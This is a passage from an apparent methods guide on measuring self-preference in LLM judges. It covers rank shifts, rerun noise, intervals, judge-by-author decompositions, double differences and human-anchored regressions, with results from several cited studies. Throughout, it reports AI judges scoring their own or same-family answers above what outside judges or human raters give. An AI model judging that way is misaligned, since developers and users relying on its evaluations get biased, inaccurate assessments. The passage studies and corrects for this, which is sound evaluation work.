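The mean rank shift of 1.22 positions has a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. The order of the judges differs considerably across the three columns. Qwen 3.5 122B scores its own answers 0.64 points higher than outside judges do, the second-largest inflation in the table, yet it ranks them above only 30.2% of their competitors. That win rate corresponds to a mean rank of about 5.9 out of eight, compared with about 6.6 from the outside judges. The outside judges rank the answers so low that, even with Qwen's more favorable ranking, they still lose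 most comparisons.

The win rate is calculated without the outside judges' opinions, so it depends on the quality of the answers, as a second part of the study shows. The eight models conducted 200 simulated consultations with a patient played by another model, and the judges ranked the transcripts after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B placed first overall at two turns and last at eight. Its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank shift stayed positive throughout, at +0.62 after two turns and +0.41 after eight.

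The score shift holds the answer fixed, but it includes the judge's leniency, which is its tendency to score every answer high or low. Leniency may explain Terra's negative figure. Subtracting each judge's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores reduces the problem.

A judge's leniency doesn't affect ranks, but an answer near the top has little room to rise. Outside judges ranked Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus's shift of +0.97 is almost the largest possible, and its fourth place in the table is weak evidence of how strongly it favours itself. Sol's answers had much more room to rise. They were also in a range where five models averaged between 20.4 and 21.7 points out of 25, so a slight extra preference could move an answer several places. Ranking judges by the size of their rank shifts is therefore risky.

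The average shift is more robust. It was +1.26 when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without a rubric, so the rubric's criteria did not produce it. Each judge received the answers in its own random order, and adjusting for position did not change the average. In the consultations, the average was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, and did not clearly depend on length.

Physicians had not finished the study's blinded review, so we can't rule out that some judges favoured their own answers for good clinical reasons. Each judge also ran only once in each condition, so we don't know how many of the individual rankings would stay the same in a second run.

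### Random selection and reruns

Two baselines help interpret a selection effect. The simpler one is a selector that picks at random. Its expected effect is zero, but the measured effect will vary between experiments. With 100 pools of four answers, two of them J's, a selector that keeps two at random will usually have an effect between −0.06 and +0.06. J's effect of +0.30 is far outside that range, while an effect of +0.04 could easily be due to chance.

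The random baseline also matters because judges sometimes end up choosing at random. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of the pairs of answers tied. Picking the top-scoring answer and breaking ties at random captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

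Ties pull a selection effect toward zero, and this is especially misleading in the reference judge. If R prefers J's answers but gives most candidates the same score, D_R will be close to zero, and nearly all of J's preference will look judge-specific. Asking for direct comparisons instead of separate scores can help. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that this change reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%.

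The second baseline is a rerun of each judge on the same pool. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness in a judge's output but often doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a zero temperature lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) rescored 15 exam items three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave essentially the same scores each time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

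An average score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many individual verdicts change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 prompts several times on one day, using a dated version at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100 between runs, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so most of the changes cancelled out.

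Yorke's way of correcting for reruns also works for two judges. Suppose J and R choose differently on 38% of prompts, J disagrees with its own rerun on 20%, and R with its own on 10%. The average rerun disagreement is 15%, leaving an excess of 23 points that rerun noise doesn't explain. If the excess were close to zero, the two judges would differ about as much as two runs of one judge.

The developer should check the selection effects the same way. If J's two runs give +0.31 and +0.29 and both of R's give +0.15, rerun noise is small compared with the remainder. If J's runs give +0.30 and +0.16, a remainder of +0.15 from the first run alone is unreliable. Both judges need reruns because stability varies widely between judges. In Ayyagari's tests on the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about 5%. Ayyagari recommends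 at least five runs per judge.

Subtracting rerun noise can also hide a real difference. If a judge often gives different verdicts on reruns, disagreement is already high, so changing the wording or the judge adds little more. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose agreement with themselves is below 90%.

### From prompts to an interval

Rerunning the judge shows how much its inconsistency affects the result, but the result also depends on which prompts the developer happened to use. Ayyagari found that the choice of prompts added more uncertainty to model rankings than the judge's inconsistency did.

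Because both judges see the same pools, the developer can work with one number per prompt. For prompt q, let d_q be the mean of the trait among J's kept answers minus its mean among R's. The average of d_q over all the prompts is the remainder. If s is the standard deviation of d_q and n the number of prompts, then:

95% interval ≈ mean of d_q ± 1.96 × s / √n

With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is 0.40 / √200 = 0.028. For a mean of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval is 0.15 ± 0.055, or about 0.09 to 0.21.

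*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question difference for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to two judges. When J's answer to a prompt is excellent, both judges' effects will usually be higher, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared variation. If each judge's effect had a standard deviation of 0.35 across prompts and the two effects correlated at 0.35, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.40. Treating the judges as if they had seen separate prompts would raise the standard deviation to 0.49 and widen the interval, which would then run from 0.08 to 0.22.

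Reruns and swapped orders of the same prompt are not independent observations. If the developer runs each judge four times on 200 prompts and treats the results as 800 independent observations, the confidence interval can be as narrow as half its correct width. Averaging the runs within each prompt first avoids this.

Resampling gives an interval without the formula. The developer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and includes every verdict from both judges on each prompt drawn. They recalculate the remainder, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Yorke used 20,000 resamples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question aren't independent.

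A permutation test estimates how often a remainder this large would arise if the labels "J" and "R" were interchangeable. For each prompt, the developer flips a coin to decide whether to swap the two labels, which reverses the sign of d_q. Repeating this for all the prompts thousands of times shows what remainders chance would produce. If 1% of them are at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

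The comparison should test the difference between the judges, not each judge separately. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two research systems on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, one system had a statistically significant lead of 0.073 (p = 0.003). With Gemini 3 Flash, its lead was 0.039, which was not significant (p = 0.219). The two estimates differ by only 0.034, less than the margin of error on either one, so these results don't show that the judges disagree. Likewise, a significant D_J and a non-significant D_R aren't enough to show that J is biased.

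Detecting a small remainder takes many prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.40, a developer needs about 500 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true remainder of 0.05. Testing many traits makes a false alarm more likely, so it helps to choose the main trait in advance. Han and Kim fixed their prompt, hypotheses and analysis code before they collected the main results, and disclosed the two changes they made later.

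Missing verdicts can break the pairing between J and R. Opus 5.5 refused 76 of Han and Kim's 10,000 requests and Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, while the other three judges refused none. The developer should compare J and R only on prompts that both judged, and check whether the excluded prompts have something in common. The interval also doesn't account for possible bias in R, so R's neutrality needs separate tests.

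### What to report

- The source and number of the prompts, the author of each answer, and any filtering before the judging.
- Both judges' exact versions, run dates, settings and full instructions, including any settings that could not match.
- The number of answers kept, the presentation orders, and the rules for ties and for conflicting orders.
- D_J, D_R and the remainder with its interval, alongside the results for scores, ranks and win rates.
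- The random-selection range, each judge's rerun disagreement, and the disagreement between the judges.
- The number of ties, refusals and missing verdicts for each judge, and the raw verdicts themselves.

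## Crossing several judges with several authors

Comparing a judge with a fixed reference judge shows how far their preferences differ. When several judges each assess answers by several authors, a developer can also estimate how much of a score comes from the judge's leniency, how much from the author, and how much from the particular pairing of judge and author.

### The judge-by-author model

Let P(j,c) be the average score that judge j gives to author c's answers, or the share of comparisons in which j picks them. With one row per judge and one column per author, these averages form a matrix. Each cell splits into four parts:

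P(j,c) = m + a_j + b_c + g_jc

Here m is the mean of all the cells. The judge effect, a_j, is judge j's leniency. The author effect, b_c, is how far above or below average c's answers score with the whole panel. The interaction, g_jc, is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting the first three terms. The judge effects and the author effects each average zero, and the interactions average zero within every row and column.

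In a matrix of scores with judges as rows and authors as columns, a lenient judge raises every score in its row and a strong author raises every score in its column. Self-preference raises only the score where the judge and author are the same model, so it shows up in the interaction term on the diagonal. That term also includes differences between the judges in general taste and skill, so it doesn't measure self-preference alone.

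### Along the row or down the column

*Who Judges Matters* applies this model to four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than strict self-preference.

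A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each cell averages the scores from the two orders. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so each judge's row averages 0.5 however the judge votes. The judge effects are therefore all zero, so leniency can't distort the result.

One simple way to measure a judge's preference for its own family is to compare the scores in its row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 points per comparison and the other three families an average of 0.460, a difference of +0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. On this measure, the Qwen judge appears strongly biased toward its own family, while the Yi judge appears fair.

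But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers higher than Yi's, with averages of 0.544 and 0.421. Subtracting these averages from each judge's score for its own family gives 0.620 − 0.544 = +0.076 for Qwen and 0.497 − 0.421 = +0.076 for Yi, so the two judges favoured their own families equally.

The model shows what went wrong. The two diagonal cells split as follows:

Qwen: 0.620 = 0.500 + 0.063 (author) + 0.057 (interaction)

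Yi: 0.497 = 0.500 − 0.060 (author) + 0.057 (interaction)

With four families, the row contrast equals 4/3 × (b + g) and the column contrast equals 4/3 × g. The factor of 4/3 arises because, when four numbers average zero, the mean of any three is minus a third of the fourth. The row contrast therefore includes the author's strength, which the column contrast excludes by holding the author fixed and changing only the judge.

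| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Gemma and Llama have almost the same row contrast, but Gemma's column contrast is more than twice as large as Llama's. Across the four families, the row contrast correlates at 0.95 with a standard estimate of ability based on wins and losses, while the column contrast correlates at −0.24. Four points are too few to rely on either correlation, but the algebra also shows that ability affects the row contrast. A permutation test shows that even with no family preference, Qwen's row contrast would average +0.084 and Yi's −0.080.

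The mistake changes the results for individual families but not their average. Author effects sum to zero, so both contrasts average about +0.067 over the four families, with a 95% interval of 0.053 to 0.084. A study that reports only the average can use either contrast.

### How well the family result holds up

Human annotators compared 400 pairs of answers, without seeing which models wrote them, to check whether quality explained the lifts. One annotator was excluded under criteria set in advance, and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs. For the 248 pairs with usable data from all four judges, a regression estimated how much an answer's log-odds of winning rose when its author and the judge belonged to the same model family. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them.

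This result is weak evidence against a quality explanation, because the design would have produced it almost regardless. Four judges assessed every pair, and for any given answer exactly one of them came from the same family as its author. Good and bad answers therefore had a same-family judge equally often, so controlling for quality could hardly change the coefficient. The same is true of the study's controls for length and author ability. The judges may still differ in how well they recognize quality. A more telling test would compare how often the Qwen judge and the other judges agree with human readers about Qwen's answers.

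A control can reduce the effect if it varies with the judge as well as the answer. The study tested a measure of stylistic similarity between judge and author, but it did not predict the verdicts. The probability that each judge's model assigned to the text of each answer was more informative. Same-family answers were about twice as predictable to the judge per token, and adding predictability to the regression cut the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a fall of 61%. Familiar-looking text may therefore explain much of the preference, but the study rightly does not claim that it causes 61% of it. A judge could find its family's answers both more predictable and better for some third reason, and coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when a variable is added, even if that variable explains nothing about the cause.

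Position bias was much larger than family preference. Changing the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs (78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen). Random inconsistency can't explain the two highest rates. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Gemma's verdicts must have depended on the order, and its rate is the one expected from a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

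Reversed pairs count as ties, which keeps position bias from being mistaken for family preference but also shrinks any real preference. If Gemma reversed as often on pairs that included its own family, its support of 0.543 means it chose Gemma's answers about 70% of the time when its verdict was consistent. Across all families, counting only consistent pairs triples the average lift to 0.211. That figure isn't a better estimate, because some judges contribute many more consistent pairs than others and a judge may be more consistent when its preference is strong.

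The study repeated part of the judging with smaller, unquantised models (which run at higher numerical precision) and found nearly the same overall lift, 0.066. In this repeat, the lifts for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All four model families date from 2024, so the existence of the effect is better established than its size in current models.

### Scores need a second subtraction

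Comparing down a column is enough for forced choices but not for scores. A judge can give every author low marks, and the column contrast then includes the judge's leniency as well as the interaction.

The scientific benchmark by Brueckner and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. Two of its three judges, gpt-5.6-sol and grok-4.5, were also among the nine contestants. On average, gpt-5.6-sol gave its own work 7.90 out of ten and the other two judges gave it 8.10, so it seems to score itself slightly low. Grok-4.5 seems to score itself high, since it gave its own work 7.26 and the other two judges gave it 6.80.

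But sol also gave the other eight models an average of only 5.06, compared with 6.09 from the other judges. It marked everyone else down by about a point and itself by a fifth of a point. The *double difference* takes this into account:

self-preference of j = (j's score for itself − j's score for others) − (other judges' score for j − other judges' score for others)

| Judge | Own answers, judge minus other judges | Other models' answers, judge minus other judges | Double difference |
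|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 7.90 − 8.10 = −0.20 | 5.06 − 6.09 = −1.03 | +0.83 |
| grok-4.5 | 7.26 − 6.80 = +0.46 | 6.11 − 5.76 = +0.35 | +0.11 |

The second subtraction removes leniency and reverses the order of the two judges. But it assumes that a judge is equally lenient toward every author, and sol was not. Its scores were 1.82 points below the other judges' for claude-opus-5 but only 0.37 below for gemma-4-31b-it. Brueckner and colleagues point out that weak models already score near the bottom of the scale, where a strict judge has little room to mark them down. Including them makes sol look less strict with its rivals than it is and moves the double difference toward zero.

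The double difference therefore depends heavily on the comparison author. With the third judge, qwen3.8-max, as the reference, sol's double difference is +1.59 when claude-opus-5 is the only comparison, +1.01 with grok-4.5, and +0.03 with gemma-4-31b-it. The average over all eight comparison authors is +0.80. The average over the four from other developers whose scores were not near the bottom of the scale is +1.36. A developer should report the double difference for each comparison author, or at least leave out authors whose scores are bunched at one end of the scale. The comparison should also exclude the judge's sibling models. Sol was lenient with gpt-5.6-luna, which is from the same developer, and the double difference with luna as the comparison is only +0.24.

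Even the larger estimates could reflect real faults in its rivals' work that only sol noticed.

### Residuals and regression

The double difference uses averages, but Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) made a similar correction for each answer in *M-GATE*, a multilingual benchmark. Each tested model translated English sentences into another language and back, and three small judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored from one to five how much of the meaning survived. For every translation, the study subtracted the average of the other two judges' scores from each judge's score. This *residual* removes the translation's quality, to the extent that the other judges recognised it. The study then compared each judge's average residual for its own developer's models with its average residual for other developers' models.

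| Judge's developer | Raw gap, own developer's models minus others | Residual, own developer's models | Residual, other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.284 | −0.073 | −0.080 | +0.007 |
| Google | +0.355 | 0.000 | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| OpenAI | +0.181 | +0.102 | +0.103 | −0.001 |

Most of the raw gap disappears because these developers' models translate well and all three judges gave them high scores. The last step is necessary because some judges give higher scores overall. In the OpenAI row, the judge scored its own developer's translations 0.102 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored other developers' translations higher by the same amount.

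The study's pooled estimate for all three judges, +0.025, looks too high next to these rows, probably because pooling the residuals reintroduces the effect of leniency. The lenient OpenAI judge had the most same-developer models to score (23 of the 82 tested configurations, compared with 19 for Anthropic and 10 for Google), so its leniency gets extra weight in the same-developer average. Weighting the published residuals by these counts gives a pooled gap of about +0.023, close to the reported one. Averaging the three within-judge differences with the same weights gives only about +0.007. On the benchmark's harder sentences, the pooled figure is +0.034, which can't be an average of the three judges' differences because none exceeds +0.024. A developer who pools judges should calculate the difference within each judge before pooling.

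Burkert and colleagues also looked at cases where a judge scored a translation by exactly the same model. The lifts on the harder sentences were +0.022, +0.031 and +0.036, and the pooled estimate was +0.035 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.056), which is tiny on a five-point scale. The effect may be small because the judges compared two English sentences and usually had a written statement of the meaning to look for. Sol had to form an overall opinion of a long piece of scientific work, which leaves more room for taste.

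A regression can do the same job when some judges haven't scored every answer:

score = judge effect + answer effect + λ × (1 if judge and author share a developer, otherwise 0)

The judge effect captures each judge's leniency, the answer effect captures the quality that judges agree on, and λ is the average extra favour judges give to their own developer's models. The judge and answer effects are *fixed effects*, meaning that the regression estimates a separate constant for each judge and each answer. Estimating a separate λ for each judge is safer, because a single λ would have spread the Google judge's lift over all three developers. If the regression measures self-preference instead of family preference, the last term equals 1 only when the judge wrote the answer.

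### When both judges are also contestants

With only two models, each judging its own work and the other's, a developer can detect a bias but can't determine which model has it.

Call the models A and B, let q be the amount by which A's answers are really better, and let S_A and S_B be the extra points each gives itself. A's scores then put A ahead by q + S_A, and B's scores put A ahead by q − S_B. Leniency has dropped out, because each gap is within one judge's scores. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

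(q + S_A) − (q − S_B) = S_A + S_B

The quality difference cancels, and only the sum of the two self-preferences is left.

In one real example, sol scored itself 7.90 and grok-4.5 6.15, a gap of 1.75. Grok scored sol 8.01 and itself 7.26, a gap of 0.75, also in sol's favour. The two self-preferences therefore add up to 1.00 point. If sol's work was really 0.75 points better, all of the bias is sol's. If it was 1.75 points better, sol is accurate and grok overrates itself by a full point. If it was 1.25 points better, each model overrates itself by half a point. The four scores are equally consistent with all three explanations.

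Running more prompts or switching from scores to choices doesn't separate two judges' self-preferences. In the test described at the start, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers 52.3% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, so their self-preferences sum to 2.3 percentage points. Splitting that sum required an outside panel, which preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, giving −2.2 points for Qwen and +4.5 for Llama.

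Adding a third author that doesn't judge can separate the two judges' self-preferences only if both judges would treat that author alike once leniency is removed. Both judges score the third author's work, and each judge's leniency toward it serves as the baseline. With kimi-k3 as the third author, this method assigns +1.28 to sol and −0.28 to grok. With gemma-4-31b-it, it assigns +0.30 to sol and +0.70 to grok. Both splits must add up to 1.00, but sol gets the larger share in the first and grok in the second, so the judges didn't treat both of these authors alike.

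A better solution is to use a third judge that has no answers in the pool and so cannot favour its own. One such judge, qwen3.8-max, put sol ahead of grok by 8.20 − 7.46 = 0.74 points. With that gap as the standard, sol's self-preference is 1.75 − 0.74 = +1.01 and grok's is 0.74 − 0.75 = −0.01. These figures assume that Qwen has no bias of its own between the two.

The reference judge should therefore have no answers in the pool, and preferably no answers from its family either. Having three judges isn't enough if the reference is an average that includes a contestant. In the benchmark's published figures, grok and sol are each among the reference judges for the other. Using Qwen alone as the reference changes sol's estimate only from +0.83 to +0.80, but changes grok's from +0.11 to −0.06.

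### A lift is relative to the panel

The interactions average zero down each column, so a judge can have a positive interaction with an author only if another judge has a negative one. Gemma's lift of +0.084 means that the Gemma judge supported Gemma's answers more than the other three judges did, but it doesn't show that the Gemma judge was wrong. If all four judges overrated Gemma's answers equally, the excess would raise the author effect and leave the lift unchanged.

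The lift also depends on which judges are on the panel. Suppose a model trained on Qwen's outputs replaced one of the three judges that the Qwen judge is compared with, and it also gave Qwen's answers 0.620. If the other two still averaged 0.544, the comparison figure would rise to about 0.569 and Qwen's lift would fall from 0.076 to 0.051, even though the Qwen judge's verdicts had not changed. In the actual study, removing the Qwen judge reduced the average lift from 0.067 to 0.037, while removing any other judge raised it to between 0.071 and 0.091. Papers that report a lift should therefore name the judges on the panel, just as papers that report a judge-specific remainder should name the reference.

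### Why averaging the judges is not enough

Many benchmarks deal with judge bias by averaging several judges' scores. If every judge scores every author, a strict judge lowers all the averages equally, so differences in leniency don't affect comparisons between authors. Averaging doesn't remove interactions between judges and authors, such as self-preference. With n judges, the average for an author whose own model is on the panel still includes 1/n of that judge's self-preference, while the average for an author with no model on the panel includes none.

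In the scientific benchmark, sol scored itself 1.50 points higher than claude-opus-5. The other two judges put Opus ahead, by 0.09 and 0.14. Sol's gap is large enough to outweigh both, so the average favours sol by (1.50 − 0.09 − 0.14) / 3 = 0.42, which is the lead in the published table.

Rotation has the same weakness. Each prompt goes to a single judge, and the judges take turns, so each scores every author's answers on a third of the prompts. This needs a third as many judgments and still balances leniency. But sol would still judge itself against Opus on a third of the prompts, and over many prompts its expected lead would again be 0.42. Drawing the judge at random for each prompt gives the same expected result.

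Excluding a judge only from scoring its own work can make the comparison less fair, because that judge still scores every other contestant. If sol's scores for itself were dropped, its average would rise from 8.04 to about 8.11, since even its favourable score for itself was lower than the other judges' scores for it. Opus would stay at 7.61, with sol's harsh score still included, and sol's lead would grow to 0.49. Dropping sol as a judge for *all* the contestants puts Opus ahead, with 8.22 to sol's 8.11.

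Self-preference cancels in a simple average only if every author has a judge on the panel and all the judges favour themselves equally. The four-family study comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. An equal panel's average keeps a quarter of each family's lift, between about 0.009 and 0.021, so no family gains much over another. Unbalanced panels are riskier. In *Who Judges Matters*, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of these changes, because removing one family's judge from the balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

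Unequal weights can make a panel behave almost like a single judge. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models respond to child-safety risks, combines scores from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, weighted 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. All three judges were also among the seven models tested. Each judge scores a response from one (safe) to five, and the response fails if the weighted score is at least 1.7.

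If Opus gives a two, the response fails even when both other judges give it a one, because 1.40 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.70. If Opus gives a one, the response passes unless GPT-5.4 gives at least a four, or gives a three while Gemini gives a five. Opus's choice between one and two therefore decides most verdicts. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold to match human annotators as closely as possible, which is a good reason to trust Opus's judgments in general. But a judge can agree well with people overall and still score its own answers a little too leniently. The other judges' scores would barely offset the effect of such leniency from Opus on the failure rates, while the same leniency from Gemini would rarely change a verdict.

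## Adjusting for answer quality with outside scores

A crossed panel measures how far each judge departs from the others, but all of its judges could be wrong about the same answers. To tell whether a judge favours its own answers more than they deserve, a developer needs a *quality anchor*, which is a measure of answer quality from outside the tested judge, such as human ratings, a correct answer or a third-party model's score.

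A reference judge could also supply the anchor. A selection effect uses only the judge's picks from each pool, but an anchor gives every answer its own value, so the developer can check whether the tested judge treats two equally good answers differently when one of them is its own.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

The simplest adjustment subtracts the anchor's verdict from the judge's. In the Qwen and Llama test described at the start, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the win rate each model gave its own answers with the win rate those answers got from a "gold" panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call the gap the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.

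The score rests on a small model of judging. A judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus the judge's bias toward it. If δ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival's, and b is the judge's bias toward its own answer, then:

probability of picking its own answer = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

DBG score = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

Suppose b is 0.5. If the two answers are equally good, the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, and the DBG score is +12 points. If its own answer is better by 3 units, the judge picks it 97.1% of the time instead of 95.3%, and the score is only +1.8 points. The same bias therefore gives a smaller DBG score when one author usually wins.

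This affects one of the study's comparisons, in which three models built on Qwen2.5-32B each judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Two of the three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Judge | Own win rate, gold panel | Own win rate, judge | DBG score | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.2% | 62.8% | +2.6 | +0.11 |
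| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 49.0% | 53.8% | +4.8 | +0.19 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 92.4% | 93.0% | +0.6 | +0.09 |

QwQ's DBG score is less than a quarter of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's, but QwQ wins so often that its score could not have exceeded +7.6. The last column converts the win rates to log-odds, which roughly corrects for the compression of differences near 100%. On that scale, the two models are almost equal. With 500 prompts, none of these differences is very certain.

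The study's larger differences were between models of different sizes. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of +41.7 against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the 14B version had +2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. They may be right, but a very small model could get a score like +41.7 with no self-preference. If the gold panel gives the small model 8% of the wins and the small model picks winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time, for a DBG score of +42.

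The DBG score assumes that one unit of quality moves the judge and the anchor by the same amount. If the judge responds to only a fraction β of each unit, its probability of picking its own answer is σ(βδ + b). A judge that picks at random has β = 0, so it looks biased toward itself if it writes badly and against itself if it writes well.

The score also depends on which models are on the panel. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, judging each other's answers and their own, had DBG scores of +0.4 and +21.6. When Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for a later experiment, the scores on the original answers became +3.3 and +18.7, which moved 2.9 points of apparent self-preference from the small model to the large one. Both pairs add up to 22.0 because the panel's win rate cancels out of the sum, as it did with two contestants in the previous section.

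DeepSeek-V3 was left out of the panel because it was rewriting the answers. After it rewrote both models' answers in one "attractive" style, the scores fell to +1.4 and +7.2, so wording may account for much of the preference. But the rewriting may also have brought the answers closer in quality, which would also reduce the coin-flip effect. In another experiment, versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same conversations scored +2.1 and +1.1, compared with +6.1 and +7.6 for the versions tuned by the models' own developers.

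On 100 prompts answered by two Llama models, the panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and human annotators gave it 63%. The panel and the annotators agreed on 74% of the prompts, compared with about 54% expected by chance. With so few prompts, the three-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points, so the panel's error as an anchor could still exceed most of the larger models' DBG scores. The panel's Gemini model also comes from the same developer as Gemma, one of the tested model lines.

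### A regression with a slope for quality

Some judges respond strongly to differences in quality and others barely notice them, and a regression can estimate this from the data. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, model each score that judge j gives as:

score = α + a_j + β_j × H + γ_j × own + λ × family + η_d + error

- α is a baseline common to all the scores.
- a_j is the judge's leniency.
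- H is the average human rating of the answer, and β_j is the judge's sensitivity to it. If β_j is 1, an answer that people rate one point higher gets one more point from the judge.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the judge's self-bias, the extra points it gives its own answers at a given human rating.
- "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer. It is 0 for the judge's own answers, which keeps family bias (λ, estimated for each family) separate from self-bias.
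- η_d adjusts for the dimension of quality, such as helpfulness or conciseness, because judges and people may differ more on some dimensions than on others.

The regression in the previous section inferred each answer's quality from what the judges agreed on. Here the human rating takes that role.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate the equation with a simulated judge that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25. The judge's own answer and a rival's answer both have a human rating of 0.5. The judge gives the rival's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

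For the real data, nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarisation tasks, giving 5,364 answers. Every model then judged all the answers on six dimensions. Three trained raters scored each answer on the same dimensions with the same rubric, and H is the mean of their scores.

The self-bias estimates were positive for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects are small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues put the self-bias at about 0.02, when most average scores lie between 0.90 and 1.00. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is also about 0.02, so self-bias could decide which of them ranks higher.

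Llama 3 8B's negative estimate comes largely from one dimension, faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to the material in the prompt. Human raters saw little difference between the models on faithfulness, but the Llama judges gave low scores, particularly to their own answers. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-bias was highest on logical correctness. Most judges also had more self-bias on open-ended questions than on summaries.

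The evidence for individual judges is weaker than you might expect from the number of ratings. The study uses 90% intervals, so with nine judges, about one estimate would differ significantly from zero by chance. Its standard errors allow some scores to be noisier than others, but they treat scores on the same prompt as independent. If a prompt suits GPT-4o's answer in a way the human raters missed, that will probably raise GPT-4o's scores on several dimensions. Resampling whole prompts would account for this correlation.

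A second problem is that each γ_j depends only on how judge j scores its own answers compared with other answers. Suppose every model gives higher scores to answers in GPT-4o's style, but human raters are indifferent to it. GPT-4o will then score its own answers above what their human ratings predict, and the regression will show a self-bias, even if Claude and Llama overrate the same answers by the same amount.

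In one check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues took one family at a time, removed its answers and judgments from the data, and used the average score from that family's judges as the anchor in place of the human ratings. If the models shared a preference for GPT-4o's style, this anchor would include it, and GPT-4o's apparent self-bias should shrink, but the estimates stayed similar. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and Llama 3 8B still marked its own down. This makes a shared preference a less likely explanation, although the study gives these results as graphs and describes them only as qualitatively similar.

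The main results also held under other checks. The estimates barely changed after controlling for length or allowing a nonlinear relation between human and judge scores. Excluding the two weakest models' answers slightly reduced the self-bias estimates, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

### What a noisy anchor does

Human raters disagree, so their average is a noisy measure of quality. The noise widens the intervals and also biases the estimate of self-preference, in a direction that depends on how well the judge writes.

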